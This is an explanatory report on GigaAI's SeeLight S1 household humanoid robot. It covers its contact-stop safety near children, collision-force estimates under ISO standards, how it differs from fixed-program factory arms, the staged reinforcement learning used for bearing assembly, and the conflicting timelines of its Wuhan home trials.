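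Another company, Physical Intelligence, tested its pi-0.5 model directly in unfamiliar homes in 2025, using mobile two-armed robots to tidy kitchens and bedrooms that were absent from the training data. The company found that performance in new rooms improved as it added more homes to that data. With about 100 training locations, the model did roughly as well as one that had also been trained in the test rooms. This supports collecting data in many different flats, and suggests that a month of practice in one model flat would prepare a robot poorly for another.

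Figure AI's success rate in unfamiliar homes was about 56 per cent, compared with 13.3 per cent for H01, but the chores and scoring were different, so these figures don't show which company's robot adapts better.

Even a test in new homes does not isolate the effect of moving furniture, because everything else is new too. GigaAI could check Ye Yun's claim by having S1 repeat one chore in one flat, first with the usual layout and then with the furniture rearranged. If the success rate fell from 80 to 60 per cent, about 80 attempts with each layout would probably be enough to detect the drop. At eight minutes an attempt, the time S1 spent on breakfast in June, the test would take one robot about 21 hours, not counting recharging.

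## Stopping when it touches a child or a pet

Children and pets also change a home's layout while the robot is moving. GigaAI's safeguard for them is a "compliant control mechanism" that freezes S1. Reports disagree about what triggers the freeze, which matters because the company plans trials in families with children, elderly people and pets.

Gizmochina wrote the day after the launch that the robot stops if it accidentally touches a person or pet while moving. eWeek also says that it freezes on contact. But according to tech360.tv, Zhu Zheng said that S1 freezes "upon encountering pets or children", which could mean that it stops before it touches them. eWeek and tech360.tv both drew on the *South China Morning Post*, so they are probably paraphrasing the same sentence. The discrepancy may come from translation, since the common Chinese verb 碰到 means both "bump into" and "come across".

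A robot that stops on contact has already hit the child or pet, so stopping can only shorten the push. Stopping at a distance could prevent the collision, but the robot would need cameras or scanners that cover the floor all round its base, and software that recognises a crawling baby or a cat.

Contact is the more likely meaning, because compliant control makes an arm respond to force, and a child across the room exerts no force on it. Stopping at a distance would also make S1 hard to use near children. Suppose it rolls at 0.5 metres per second, takes 0.3 seconds to recognise a child, and then brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It needs 0.8 seconds and 28 centimetres to stop. A toddler running towards it at 2 metres per second covers 1.6 metres in that time, so S1 would have to brake whenever a child came within about 1.9 metres, and it would hardly ever move in a small kitchen with a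 child in it. The project manager, Shang Dengke, told 武 that the robot will learn to read picture books and clean up after pets, and it would have to come closer than two metres to do either.

### Which sensors S1 has

No report identifies the sensors that stop the robot on contact. *GigaAI SeeLight S1 begins home pilot deployment in Wuhan, China*, on humanoid.guide, mentions only "built-in sensors". They could be torque sensors in the joints, a touch-sensitive skin or a bumper around the base, and each would protect a different part of a child's body.

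There is better evidence that S1 can measure distance. According to 武, it scans the home to make a three-dimensional map when it first enters, and recognises where the furniture stands. If the layout changes, the family tells it to "relearn the environment", and it updates the map within minutes. S1 therefore stores a map, and it must have a depth camera, a laser scanner or several ordinary cameras to make one. The same equipment could in principle detect a child, but GigaAI has not said that it does.

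The cameras and joint-position readings that GigaAI's papers document for Maker H01 don't measure force directly. A product sheet for another maker's robot, *AI 智能雙臂操作平台*, on the Chinese University of Hong Kong's website, is more specific and lists joint-torque sensing as part of the design for working safely with people. That robot is a mobile platform with two seven-joint arms, intended for warehouses, shops and elderly care.

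Cost may be one reason to leave such sensors out of a household robot. 苏 reports that a single arm for an AI massage robot, which has to press on a person's back with the right force, costs 30,000 yuan to make. Two such arms would use up 60 per cent of GigaAI's 100,000-yuan target for S1's hardware. Estimating torque from the current in each motor is cheaper, but friction in the gears makes the estimate less accurate.

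### How a compliant arm gives way

An ordinary industrial arm holds its path and pushes harder against anything in the way. A compliant arm behaves as if a spring and a damper connected its gripper to the position where the software wants it:

F = K(x_target − x) + D(v_target − v)

F is the force on the gripper, x its position and v its speed. K is the stiffness of the imaginary spring, and D is the strength of the damper, which resists sudden movement and stops the arm from bouncing.

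If a child's shoulder blocks the gripper 10 centimetres short of its target, the arm pushes with a steady 30 newtons at a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre. That is about the weight of a three-kilogram bag of rice. At 10,000 newtons per metre, the commanded force would be 1,000 newtons, and the motors would push as hard as they could.

However, a softer arm is less accurate. A one-kilogram pot would pull the arm with a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre down by more than 3 centimetres unless the software allowed for the pot's weight. Chopping a tomato requires a stiffer arm than handing someone a towel, so the software may have to change the stiffness, K, from one chore to the next. The arm would then yield least on contact when it is holding a knife.

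Compliance alone doesn't stop the robot. If the software only stops sending new targets, the last target is still 10 centimetres beyond the child's shoulder, and the arm keeps pushing with 30 newtons. To release the pressure, the software has to move the target back to the gripper's current position. GigaAI says the robot "freezes", which could mean either behaviour.

### Telling a touch from a heavy towel

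To detect contact without a sensitive skin, the software calculates the torque (turning force) that each joint should need for its current movement, and compares it with the torque the joint is actually producing:

τ_contact = τ_measured − [M(q)a + C(q, v)v + g(q) + τ_friction]

Here q, v and a are the positions, speeds and accelerations of the joints. The terms in the brackets are the torques needed to accelerate the arm, balance the forces that moving joints exert on each other, hold the arm up against gravity and overcome friction. Any remaining torque must come from outside the arm. If a shoulder joint should need 12 newton-metres but produces 15, a touch with a force of 5 newtons, 60 centimetres from the joint, would account for the extra 3.

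An unexpectedly heavy object has the same effect. A one-kilogram wet towel held 60 centimetres from the shoulder adds 5.9 newton-metres of torque there. If the robot's threshold for stopping is 3 newton-metres, it will stop every time it lifts the towel. Raising the threshold to 6 prevents this, but the robot will then miss a push of nearly 10 newtons at the gripper. It will also miss a push of almost 40 newtons on the upper arm, 15 centimetres from the shoulder, because a force close to a joint produces little torque. That push produces no torque at the joints further down the arm.

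The software can measure the towel's weight once the robot lifts it and include that weight in the expected torque. But many chores involve deliberate contact. Wiping a table requires pressing on it, and a curtain resists being pulled. The software has to account for the force each chore should produce, or it will classify the chore as a collision.

False alarms add up quickly because the software checks so often. At 1,000 checks a second, it makes 28.8 million in the eight hours that S1 runs on one charge, so even an error rate of one in a million would freeze the robot about 29 times. Engineers can require several suspicious readings in a row before the robot stops, but this delays the stop slightly.

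Ye Yun's claim in Chen and Liu that S1 keeps working "even when deliberately disrupted" is therefore hard to interpret. If someone moved the bread, the claim doesn't conflict with a contact stop. If someone pushed the arm and S1 carried on, the robot would need a way to tell that push from a child's. GigaAI has not explained what the disruption was, or what makes S1 start again after it freezes.

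GigaBrain is too slow to control the stop. GigaBrain-0.7 takes 0.221 seconds to produce new movements, and in that time a gripper travelling at half a metre per second covers 11 centimetres. The stop has to run in a faster, separate program, preferably one that still works when the AI model or the network fails. 苏 reports that at the Wuzhen internet expo in November, one robot stopped responding properly and its data arrived late, which spoiled a demonstration. A similar delay in a safety stop could injure someone.

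### How hard a moving arm hits

The peak force of a collision depends on the speed v, the stiffness k of the body part, and the reduced mass μ, which combines the masses on both sides:

F = v√(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_robot + 1/m_body

This formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, incorporated its contents. The specification gives a mass, a stiffness and a permitted force for each part of an adult's body.

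GigaAI has published no mass for S1's arms. The table uses an assumed effective mass of 4 kilograms and an assumed speed of 0.5 metres per second.

| Body part | Mass | Stiffness | Calculated peak force | Limit for a brief impact | Limit for clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 4.4 kg | 150,000 N/m | 280 N | No contact allowed | 130 N |
| Face | 4.4 kg | 75,000 N/m | 198 N | No contact allowed | 65 N |
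| Chest | 40 kg | 25,000 N/m | 151 N | 280 N | 140 N |
| Hand | 0.6 kg | 75,000 N/m | 99 N | 280 N | 140 N |

For the chest, the reduced mass is 3.64 kilograms, and 0.5 × √(3.64 × 25,000) gives a force of 151 newtons, which is within the limit for an adult. A toddler is much more exposed, because a two-year-old's head is about level with the kitchen worktop, where S1's grippers do much of their work.

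The limits are for adult workers. The pressure limits came from tests in which researchers pressed a probe against 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. There are no separate limits for children or for elderly people with brittle bones. Using the formula for a child without adjusting the limits would be misleading, because a lighter body moves away more easily and so receives a slightly smaller force. With a 12-kilogram toddler and the adult chest stiffness, the calculated force falls from 151 to 137 newtons, even though the toddler's ribs are far more delicate.

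A contact stop does little about this first peak. The force peaks about 19 milliseconds after the first touch on the chest, and after 8 milliseconds on the face. The software may detect the contact in that time, but the arm still has to slow down. The stop is more useful against whatever follows, such as the arm pinning the child to a cupboard. The practical ways to reduce the first blow are low speed, light arms and padding. Halving the speed halves the force, though Shen and Du report complaints that household robots move so slowly that they seem to dawdle.

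The base could be more dangerous than the arms because it carries the whole robot. If S1 weighs 100 kilograms and rolls into an adult's shin at half a metre per second, the same formula gives about 800 newtons, against a limit of 260. This estimate is pessimistic because it uses the adult's full 75 kilograms as the mass of the shin. A soft bumper with a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre would reduce the force to about 220 newtons, but would have to compress by more than 4 centimetres. Torque sensors in the arms would not reliably detect such a collision, so the base needs its own sensors.

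### What the standard for home robots requires

The industrial limits don't apply to a robot in a home kitchen. The international safety standard for personal care robots is ISO 13482, first published in 2014. China has adopted it as a voluntary national standard, GB/T 36530. S1 fits the ISO category of "mobile servant robot", a robot that moves around and handles objects for people.

The standard requires the maker to identify the hazards, remove them by design where possible, add protective functions for the rest, and warn users about any that remain. The hazards include collisions, crushing, hot surfaces, loss of stability and mistakes by the robot's decision-making software. If safety depends on a control function, such as stopping on contact, the maker must show that the function is reliable enough for the risk. A demonstration in which S1 stops once against a hand would not meet that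 requirement.

ISO 13482 does not list the forces a robot may exert on a child. The maker must choose and justify suitable limits, so a certificate would be more informative if GigaAI also published the forces it had tested. The launch and trial coverage does not mention S1 being certified to either version of the standard. A promotional text from 今日热点网 lists the safety of children and elderly people as one of the difficulties of real homes but gives no details of how S1 deals with it. It also announces plans for robots to greet and guide shoppers in the Red Star Macalline chain of furniture malls, where they would meet many children who had never seen a robot before.

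Recent incidents show why test results would be useful. *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it* (Ulanoff, June 2026) described a video of a humanoid, apparently a Unitree G1, accidentally kicking a child in the chest. S1 has no legs, but a swinging arm could hit a child at the same height. In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, sued the company, alleging that it had fired him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure denied this and said it had dismissed him for poor performance.

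### When freezing is dangerous

If a child bumps into S1 while it is cooking, the robot should stop moving its arms towards the child, but the pan will still be hot, and someone or something has to turn off the hob before the oil starts to smoke or burn. Freezing with the pan half-lifted is worse, because the robot may be holding hot oil above the child's head. The safest response might be to lower the pan slowly, which a robot can't do if it is programmed to stop all movement on contact.

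If S1 stops while holding a knife, a child can still run into the blade, which the locked gripper holds firmly in place. The force limits help little here because they assume blunt contact. A blade pressing on one square millimetre of skin with only 10 newtons exerts 1,000 newtons per square centimetre, several times the pressure the industrial specification allows anywhere on the body. S1 would therefore need to detect people before contact and keep them away from the knife.

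The third hazard is a trapped hand. S1 might lower its arm onto a child's fingers on a worktop, detect the contact and freeze. If brakes lock the joints, the arm keeps squeezing, and the child can't lift it. The clamping limits in the table apply here, but even a sustained force below them could frighten or injure a small child. A compliant arm that stays powered can release the pressure and let an adult push it away. Cutting the power may be safe with some arms, but an arm without brakes can drop onto the hand.

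S1's wheels make it easier to stop without falling over. A two-legged robot has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so if it freezes or loses power it may fall on the person it has touched. A wheeled base can simply stop, as long as it doesn't brake too hard. If the robot's centre of mass is 70 centimetres above the floor and 25 centimetres behind the front edge of its base, it begins to tip forward when it brakes at about 3.5 metres per second squared. If the smaller base and longer reach planned for S2 raise the centre of mass to 80 centimetres and cut the distance to the edge to 20, the new robot will begin to tip at about 2.5, so it will have to drive more slowly or take longer to stop.

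## How it differs from a fixed-task factory robot

Most factory arms work behind a fence, so they never have to stop for a child. The fence is one of the ways engineers arrange the surroundings so that a robot can repeat one set of movements without seeing or deciding anything. GigaAI presents S1 as the opposite of such a machine.

### How a factory arm works

Suppose an arm has to move cups from a tray to a box. A technician uses a handheld controller, called a teach pendant, to drive the arm to a point just above a cup, and saves the position of every joint as a waypoint. The technician then saves more waypoints, including those where the gripper closes on the cup and opens over the box. The finished program is a list of waypoints with a speed for each move and commands for the gripper.

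The program contains no information about cups, so it works only if every cup is where the technician's cup was. Engineers therefore build a fixture, a holder in which the part can sit in only one position. Rules called interlocks control the timing by keeping one machine still until another sends a signal, for example from a sensor that detects a cup in the fixture. The fenced area is called a cell, and opening its gate triggers a switch that stops the arm. With nobody inside, the arm can safely be fast, heavy and stiff.

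Manufacturers rate such arms by their repeatability. Under the international standard ISO 9283, the arm returns to the same point 30 times, and testers measure how far each stop is from the average position:

repeatability = average distance + 3 × standard deviation of the distances

ABB, a maker of industrial robots, lists a repeatability of about 0.02 millimetres for the IRB 1200, a small arm for assembly and packing. It lists 0.42 seconds for a standard cycle in which the arm lifts a one-kilogram load 25 millimetres, carries it 300 millimetres sideways and lowers it. A repeatable arm can still be inaccurate, stopping half a millimetre from the coordinates in its program. But if a technician taught the point by driving the arm there, the error does no harm because it is the same every time.

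### A cup 10 centimetres out of place

Suppose a cup is 8 centimetres wide and a gripper has jaws 2 centimetres thick that open to 10 centimetres. If someone moves the cup 10 centimetres towards one of the jaws, it extends from 6 to 14 centimetres from the taught point. That jaw comes down between 5 and 7 centimetres from the point, so it lands on the rim and may break the cup. If the cup has moved at right angles to the jaws instead, they close on air. A basic program then moves the empty gripper to the box, opens it and starts again. A program with a check for this error raises an alarm when the jaws close too far.

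Engineers can solve this problem without a learned model. A camera above the tray measures how far the cup has shifted, and the controller adds that shift to each waypoint at the tray. If the taught position is (400, 200) in millimetres and the cup has moved by (100, 0), the arm goes to (500, 200). Many factory arms work this way. However, an engineer has to foresee the problem and write the correction, and the program may still fail if a tea towel covers half the cup.

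A VLA such as GigaBrain produces each chunk of movements from the current images, not from a stored position for the cup, so it should reach differently when the cup is in a new place. This depends on the training. A shift of 10 centimetres is within the range of the training examples if the demonstrators put the cup all over the worktop. But if they always put it in the same spot, the network may have learned to reach for that spot.

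| Situation | Arm with a basic fixed program | Robot with a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Cup in its usual place | Takes the same path every time | Usually succeeds, with small variations in the path |
| Cup 10 cm to one side | Misses the cup or hits it | Reaches for the new position if training covered similar ones |
| Cup missing | Waits for the sensor, or carries nothing | May stop, repeat a movement or grasp something else |
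| Taller cup | May knock it over | May adjust, but less reliably if the cup is unfamiliar |
| New destination | Needs new waypoints | May need only a new instruction |

GigaAI has not published a test with a displaced cup. In the closest demonstration, PiPER arms put a pepper in a named container, with the containers in random positions relative to each other. Ye and colleagues show that the general model can do this without further training, but they give no success rate. In their comparison of backbones, they also note that the objects' positions varied only within a limited range for one result, a perfect score at clearing a desk. A model's score can evidently depend heavily on how far the objects move.

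### Dancing robots and household robots

Ye Yun told China Daily that S1's intelligence lies in completing long, multistep housework in real homes "rather than mechanically repeating single actions". Zhu Zheng instead compared household robots with the humanoids that dance and do flips on stage. Zhu told Shen and Du that those feats rely mainly on the robot's "cerebellum", named after the part of the human brain that coordinates movement and balance, whereas household robots depend on the "brain" because they have to understand their surroundings, plan tasks and keep learning.

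Zhu is right that developers can teach much of a dance in simulation. Thousands of virtual robots attempt the same flip, and the software rewards those that follow the choreography and stay upright. The floor is flat and the steps are known in advance, so the robot needs to sense little beyond its own body. Housework is harder to simulate because it involves wet cloth, food and cupboards that differ from home to home.

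But a dancing robot can combine learned control with a fixed script. It has learned to keep its balance when a foot slips, yet it performs the same routine every night. The contrast also seems to understate how much housework depends on physical skill. Maker H01's trouble with spoons seemed to come mainly from grasping, which suggests that S1 needs a good "cerebellum" as well as understanding.

Li Yonglu, an associate professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, relates the difficulty to Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that computers could reach adult level at board games more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. He argued that evolution had refined those skills over hundreds of millions of years, so people find them effortless and underestimate how hard they are. Li told the Chinese magazine Vista, as Shen and Du report,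 that tasks such as grasping objects and folding clothes can be harder for AI than Go or mathematics. Li adds that robots also still struggle with judgement and reasoning, which supports Zhu's point about the "brain".

A factory arm avoids the paradox because its fixture does the work of perception. The engineers have already determined where the cup is.

### Why homes are harder

Factories have fixed routes, predictable lighting and repetitive tasks, while in a home the same cup may be in the kitchen one day and the bedroom the next, according to China Daily's *Robotics companies eye homes as potential market* (2026). Guo Renjie, founder of the robot maker Zeroth, told reporters that homes are not standardised and keep changing. Guo also said household robots need special dimensions and small joints to keep their weight down, according to tech360.tv.

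One response is to make homes more like factories. Swancor, the company behind the small Qiyuan robots, is working with a furniture firm in Guangzhou on "robot-ready homes", whose furniture and smart controls, like fixtures in a factory, make it easier for a robot to find and handle things. Such homes could also help S1, but GigaAI claims that S1 can manage in an unadapted home.

Training data are also scarcer for household robots. A factory station that handles one part every ten seconds for 20 hours a day repeats its task 7,200 times. A hundred households that each make one bed a day would take 72 days to produce as many examples, and all the beds would be different. In May the Shenzhen company OneRobotics announced a 45-million-yuan deal to collect data on jobs such as tidying and storage in kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and balconies. Zhang Jianzhong, the head of the chip company Moore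 Threads, described the field's data shortage as an even greater problem than the small size of today's robot models, according to Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Lags LLMs by at Least Five Years, Experts Say* (2026).

A household robot also has to switch between tasks. A factory can spend months preparing a robot for a single job because the robot will then do it for years. A family wants a robot to make breakfast, then do the laundry, then clean the bathroom, and each job requires different movements and has different criteria for being finished.

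Wang Xingxing, founder of the humanoid robot maker Unitree, sees "significant potential" in homes but calls them "challenging" at this stage, according to eWeek, which cites Fast Company. He says factory and farm uses are developing quickly. Wang Feili, an analyst at UBS Securities, expects industrial uses to grow first over the next three to five years.

### How Maker H01 learned to fit a bearing

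Coverage of S1's launch contrasts it with both factory humanoids and ordinary robot arms. According to tech360.tv, industrial humanoids rely on "hard-coded algorithms and pre-configured routines". This is not true of all of them, since GigaAI itself has trained H01 to do an assembly job using GigaBrain-0.7.

H01 installs bearings, which let a shaft turn with little friction. It takes a workpiece from a bin, carries it to an assembly station, picks up a bearing, lines it up, fits it and returns the finished piece. Ye and colleagues trained the model in three stages.

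After the first stage, in which the model learned from demonstrations of the task, H01 succeeded in 20 per cent of trials. Demonstrations mostly show a job going well, so if the robot puts the workpiece down slightly crooked, it may face a situation none of them covered, and every later step starts from that error.

The second stage is offline reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from recordings of the robot's own attempts. These include failures and moments when a person stepped in. The software scores each stretch of movement by its advantage:

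A = G − V

A stretch's advantage, A, is G − V, where G is the total reward that followed, based mainly on progress with the task, and V is the reward the software predicted from that situation. GigaAI adapted a method called advantage-weighted regression, which gives each stretch a training weight of exp(A/β), where β controls how strongly the advantage counts. In an invented example where β is 0.3 and the predicted reward is 0.5, a stretch that earns 0.8 has an advantage of 0.3 and a weight of 2.72. One that earns 0.2 has an advantage of −0.3 and a weight of 0.37, so the model learns about seven times as much from the better stretch. Success rose to 60 per cent without the robot practising while the model was learning.

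In the third stage, online reinforcement learning, the improved model ran on the robot again. When H01 reached a situation it couldn't handle, such as a misaligned bearing, an operator took over and corrected it, and the correction became a new training example. A second network, the critic, estimated how well the attempt was going, and rewards for progress and for finishing the task guided further updates. The cycle then repeated with the updated model. At the end of this stage, H01 succeeded in every trial.

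| Task | Robot | Demonstrations only | After offline learning | After online learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installing a bearing | Maker H01 | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Installing a mechanical link | PiPER | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| Threading and tightening a cable tie | PiPER-X | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| Packing a gift box | PiPER-X | 80% | 90% | 100% |

If H01 had ten trials at each stage, the low end of GigaAI's usual range, it went from two successes to ten. A gap that wide would occur by luck less than one time in a thousand. The last step, from six to ten, is less certain on its own, but the same pattern on all four tasks is unlikely to be luck.

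Ten successes in a row are far from proof of factory reliability. A robot that fails one time in 20 would succeed ten times in a row about 60 per cent of the time, yet it would fail three times an hour on a line that fits a bearing every minute. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Chinese startup Galbot accelerates humanoid robotics application* (2025) gives a success rate of 99.9 to 99.99 per cent, apparently the level Galbot considers necessary. H01 would need about 3,000 consecutive successes to show 99.9 per cent with reasonable confidence. GigaAI has not said how many corrections the robot needed or how long it takes to fit one bearing.

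The same method could improve S1's housework, and the gift box shows that it isn't limited to industrial parts. But H01 was able to practise at the same assembly station with an operator standing by. A family would have to put up with S1's failures in their kitchen, and what the robot learned there might not carry over to other kitchens.

### Humanoids on production lines

Other companies are also putting humanoids into factories. From 23 to 28 June 2026, eight Agibot humanoids worked around the clock on a tablet computer line at Longcheer Technology in Nanchang. According to company figures in Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), they loaded, unloaded and moved parts to within 1 millimetre, and told good products from faulty ones without a mistake. Agibot has not said in these accounts how much of the work a learned model controlled, so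 the trial is better evidence that humanoids can do production-line work than that a learned model can control them.

The first Agibot workstation took about four months to set up, and later copies took one to two weeks. A factory can reuse the initial setup work at many identical stations. S1's developers can't rely on that, because the next flat will differ from the one in Wuhan.

Humanoid robots do not yet work efficiently, even in orderly surroundings. UBTech, another Chinese manufacturer, said in January 2026 that its Walker S2 was at most half as efficient as a person, according to MERICS's *UBTech*. An expert told Fortune (2026) that humanoids were still expensive, fragile and dependent on highly structured environments. Many factories also have little need for humanoids because they already own robotic arms for repetitive jobs.

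### Where the difference lies

The contrast between factory and household robots therefore combines two separate differences: whether the robot follows a fixed program or uses learned control, and whether its surroundings are ordered or changing. H01 uses learned control to fit bearings at an orderly workstation. A robot vacuum cleaner copes with a changing home mainly through rules that engineers wrote, though it does only one simple job. S1 attempts the hardest combination, using a learned model to do many jobs in a home that keeps changing.

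A fixed program is usually the better choice where the surroundings stay the same. The IRB 1200's repeatability is about 50 times finer than the 1 millimetre Agibot reports. The ABB arm gets halfway through its cycle in the time GigaBrain-0.7 takes to calculate its next movements. The fixed program also needs no training data. Because the arm follows the same path every time, engineers can check all of it for collisions in advance, and if something goes wrong they can find the waypoint or signal that caused it. A neural network may produce a movement nobody has seen before, and its developers can't correct it by editing one line.

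These advantages explain why fixed-task robots are still far more common. China alone installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the Macao Government Information Bureau, while companies sold about 16,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025. Macao Magazine reports that industrial robots in the most automated plants can run for long periods with little human help. Homes also have fixed-program machines, such as the washing machine, which repeats its cycle reliably because the clothes are shut inside a drum. S1 handles the less orderly work before and after the wash.

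## The home trials in Wuhan

GigaAI planned to test S1 in homes by putting 100 robots into housing for high-tech workers in Wuhan from the end of May 2026. It would then lend robots for free to ordinary families in the city, particularly those with elderly people, children or pets. Reports agree about the workers' housing, but their dates for the family trials range from July 2026 to June 2027.

### Two timetables

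The later date comes from launch coverage. eWeek's *China Is Testing Household Humanoid Robots That Can Cook* (2026) puts the free trials in the first half of 2027, and humanoid.guide repeats that date from Fast Company. But in early June, Zhu Zheng told Shen and Du that trials in ordinary households would open in the third quarter of 2026. In July, *市场规模将破110亿美元！频频出圈的人形机器人，为何难以走进家门？* (房, 龙 and colleagues, 2026) gave the same quarter and reported that S1 had entered Guanggu Zhiyu, a housing development for skilled workers in Optics Valley, on 31 May.

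| Report | Workers' housing | Family homes |
|---|---|---|
| eWeek, 25 May | 100 robots from the end of May | First half of 2027 |
| 武, 7 June | First 100 robots already there | 100 free places in the third quarter of 2026 |
| China Daily, 8 June | Not mentioned | 100 robots from the third quarter of 2026 |
| 房 and colleagues, 2 July | Testing since 31 May | In batches from the third quarter of 2026 |
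| 今日热点网, 25 August | Robots at work | No date |

Both dates are for free trials in Wuhan with the same kinds of household, so they are probably for the same programme. Either GigaAI brought it forward after the launch or the first reports gave the wrong date.

The number of robots is also uncertain. 武 wrote on 7 June that the first hundred had been placed in the housing. Eight days later, Dou reported that S1 had about 100 orders and that mass delivery would begin in the next quarter. If Dou is right, far fewer than 100 robots may have been in the housing in June. The only detailed account of the robots working there describes two of them.

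According to humanoid.guide, S1 should reach shops in June 2027 at about $15,000. This looks like a garbled version of GigaAI's hardware cost target, which is 100,000 yuan (about $14,700) by the same month. Project manager Shang Dengke expects robots like S1 to reach ordinary homes much later, in three to five years. 武 describes this forecast as optimistic.

### What had happened by December

GigaAI does not appear to have published any results from the trial. The latest public account seems to be the company's promotional text of 25 August, carried by 今日热点网. In it, GigaAI says that S1 has started work in real homes at Guanggu Zhiyu and calls SeeLight the first consumer robot brand to operate at scale in households. The text does not say how many homes were involved, how many chores the robot did or how often it failed. It was published about five weeks before the end of the third quarter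 and does not mention any ordinary family receiving a robot.

房 and colleagues give the longest list of what S1 does at Guanggu Zhiyu. It sorts and folds clothes, fetches and puts away tableware, tidies the kitchen, returns things to their places on a table, carries objects between rooms and keeps people company. They do not mention frying eggs, making beds or cleaning a toilet, all of which S1 does in the company's film.

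The SeeLight S2 and the GigaBrain-1 model were also due in the third quarter, but GigaAI does not seem to have released either by early December. *Wuhan debuts Shiguang S1 home humanoid robot* reported that GigaBrain-1 would help S1 move more precisely in homes and handle new tasks. In August the company published GigaBrain-0.7 instead. It also launched a two-legged robot, according to 香港商報's *極佳視界發布通用雙足人形機器人Maker L01 曾獲華為哈勃投資* (2026).

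Robotics products are often late, so the delay doesn't show that the trial went badly. GigaAI may have found more demand in factories. Dou reports that the car-parts maker Longsheng Technology agreed in June to take 1,000 Maker robots over three years, ten times the number of S1 orders. 智东西's *3个月狂揽35亿，全球顶配资本集体重仓极佳视界* (2026) also contrasts a hundred robots for homes with a thousand for industry.

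China Daily reported that GigaAI had received more than 2,000 messages from people who wanted to take part, about 20 for each free place. One came from a couple, both 75, who struggled with cooking and cleaning and hoped the robot would also remind them to take their medicine. Zhu said the company would choose homes that reflected real life and a range of family types. The choice of homes will affect any results, because a robot with a large base will do better in a spacious flat without stairs.

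### The demonstration in the model apartment

On 5 June, Wu visited a flat of about 150 square metres in Optics Valley, which is large for a Chinese city. Shen and Du call it a model apartment, so it was furnished like a home but probably had no residents.

Two S1 robots worked there at the same time. One rolled to the counter, picked up bread, heated chicken wings in the microwave and brought the food to the table. It also cleared the table and loaded the dishwasher. The other took clothes out of a dryer, folded them and put them in a wardrobe.

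The bread and chicken were on the table less than eight minutes after the order. Heating food involves more than ten steps, such as grasping the food, opening and closing doors and timing the microwave, so each step took less than 48 seconds on average, including heating time. A person would be considerably faster. Neither account gives a time for the dishes or the laundry.

The accounts differ about what S1 was told to do. Shen and Du give the order as "Xiaoguang, please prepare breakfast", which leaves the robot to decide what to make. 武, who was in the flat, reports asking for bread and then for chicken wings heated in the microwave. Naming the foods and the appliance leaves the robot much less to plan. S1 may have received both orders at different times, but 武's account is the safer evidence because 武 spoke to the robot directly.

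Shen and Du based their description of the chores on the China News Service report, and Zhu supplied their photograph. eWeek relied on Shen and Du and on China Daily. The three articles therefore draw on one visit and on interviews with the company. 武 mentions no failed attempts or help from staff.

### What a month of practice means for a new home

Shen and Du report that the robots learned these chores in less than a month of on-site training. S1 had been in Guanggu Zhiyu for only five days when Wu saw it, so most of that training probably took place before the trial officially began.

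When S1 moves to another home, it can map the rooms by itself, but it needs far more time to learn the chores. Each step of heating food needed over a thousand rounds of training. If a round were one attempt lasting 30 seconds, ten steps would take 83 hours. Seven chores of that size would take 583 hours, or 36 days for two robots working eight hours a day. This is a little more than the month GigaAI had, so the team may have used more robots or done some of the rounds in simulation.

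GigaAI could not repeat that in 100 homes before each trial began. According to 苏, the robotics researcher Liu Shaoshan thinks that nobody can train a separate system for every household, and that companies will compete on how quickly their robots adapt to new tasks. Ye Yun agrees. He told 房 and colleagues that S1 must rely on the general abilities of its underlying model, and that the company's latest method matches the results of full training with about a tenth of the data. If the same saving applied to a new flat, the 583 hours would fall to about 58, or less than four days for two robots, which would be practical for a trial but still inconvenient for a family.

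An American company, Sunday Robotics, has since reported doing without this step for one chore, folding clothes. According to 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*, its robot Memo was tested in 20 unfamiliar homes in autumn 2026 with no extra training. Over several weeks it did 121 folding jobs, totalling 1,860 garments. It worked without remote control for 99.8 per cent of the time and had no hardware failures.

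These are Sunday's own figures, and 99.8 per cent is a share of working time, not a success rate, because a robot can fold a shirt badly without anybody taking over. Sunday also chose the families from its own waiting list. But it gave the number of homes, jobs and garments and the amount of human help, and GigaAI has given none of these for Wuhan. Memo's result suggests that a robot can learn one chore well enough to do it in a stranger's home, whereas S1 has to do this with at least seven chores.

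### The slow results were probably from another robot

Shen and Du also pass on reports from users of "robots' housekeeping services" that tidying four books could take more than five minutes, that folding one garment could take more than ten, and that the robot sometimes spilled water when it reached for a mug. eWeek repeated these figures in an article about S1 as if they came from the Wuhan trial.

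Shen and Du do not name the robot, and it was probably not S1. In early June, S1 was not yet available to families, but another Chinese company, X Square Robot, was already sending robots to paying customers. Its cleaning service, run with the platform 58.com, cost 149 yuan for three hours. AFP's *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China's living rooms* (2026) describes the robot as a tall, wheeled machine with cameras and two claws that worked alongside a human cleaner in Beijing homes.

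A technology blogger who tested this service had very similar complaints, according to 金角财经's *149元请机器人上门保洁，自变量的野心藏不住了* (2026). The robot got stuck near the front door for ten minutes. When it tidied a desk, it often paused for a minute or two before a simple action. It recognised the shoes but not the shoe cabinet, so it left the shoes under the cabinet. It then used the same gripper to fold a pillow cover, which it dropped on the floor. The human cleaner did most of the cleaning.

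This account doesn't include the four books or the ten-minute garment, so the match is likely but unconfirmed. Either way, the figures should not count against S1. S1's eight-minute breakfast also doesn't prove that it is faster, since S1 had trained for weeks in the home where it was tested, while the X Square robot had never seen its test home before.

### Why long chores fail

Even a robot that rarely makes mistakes will often fail at a long chore. If a chore has *n* steps, and the robot completes each with probability *p*, the chance that all of them succeed is

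P = pⁿ

At 95 per cent per step, a chore with 20 steps succeeds only 36 per cent of the time. Now suppose the robot notices every failed step and gets one more try, with the same chance as before. A step then fails only if both tries fail, so the chance for the whole chore becomes

P = [1 − (1 − p)²]ⁿ

This raises the chance of completing the 20 steps to 95 per cent.

| Steps in the chore | 95% per step | 99% per step | 95% per step, with one retry |
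|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 98% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 95% |
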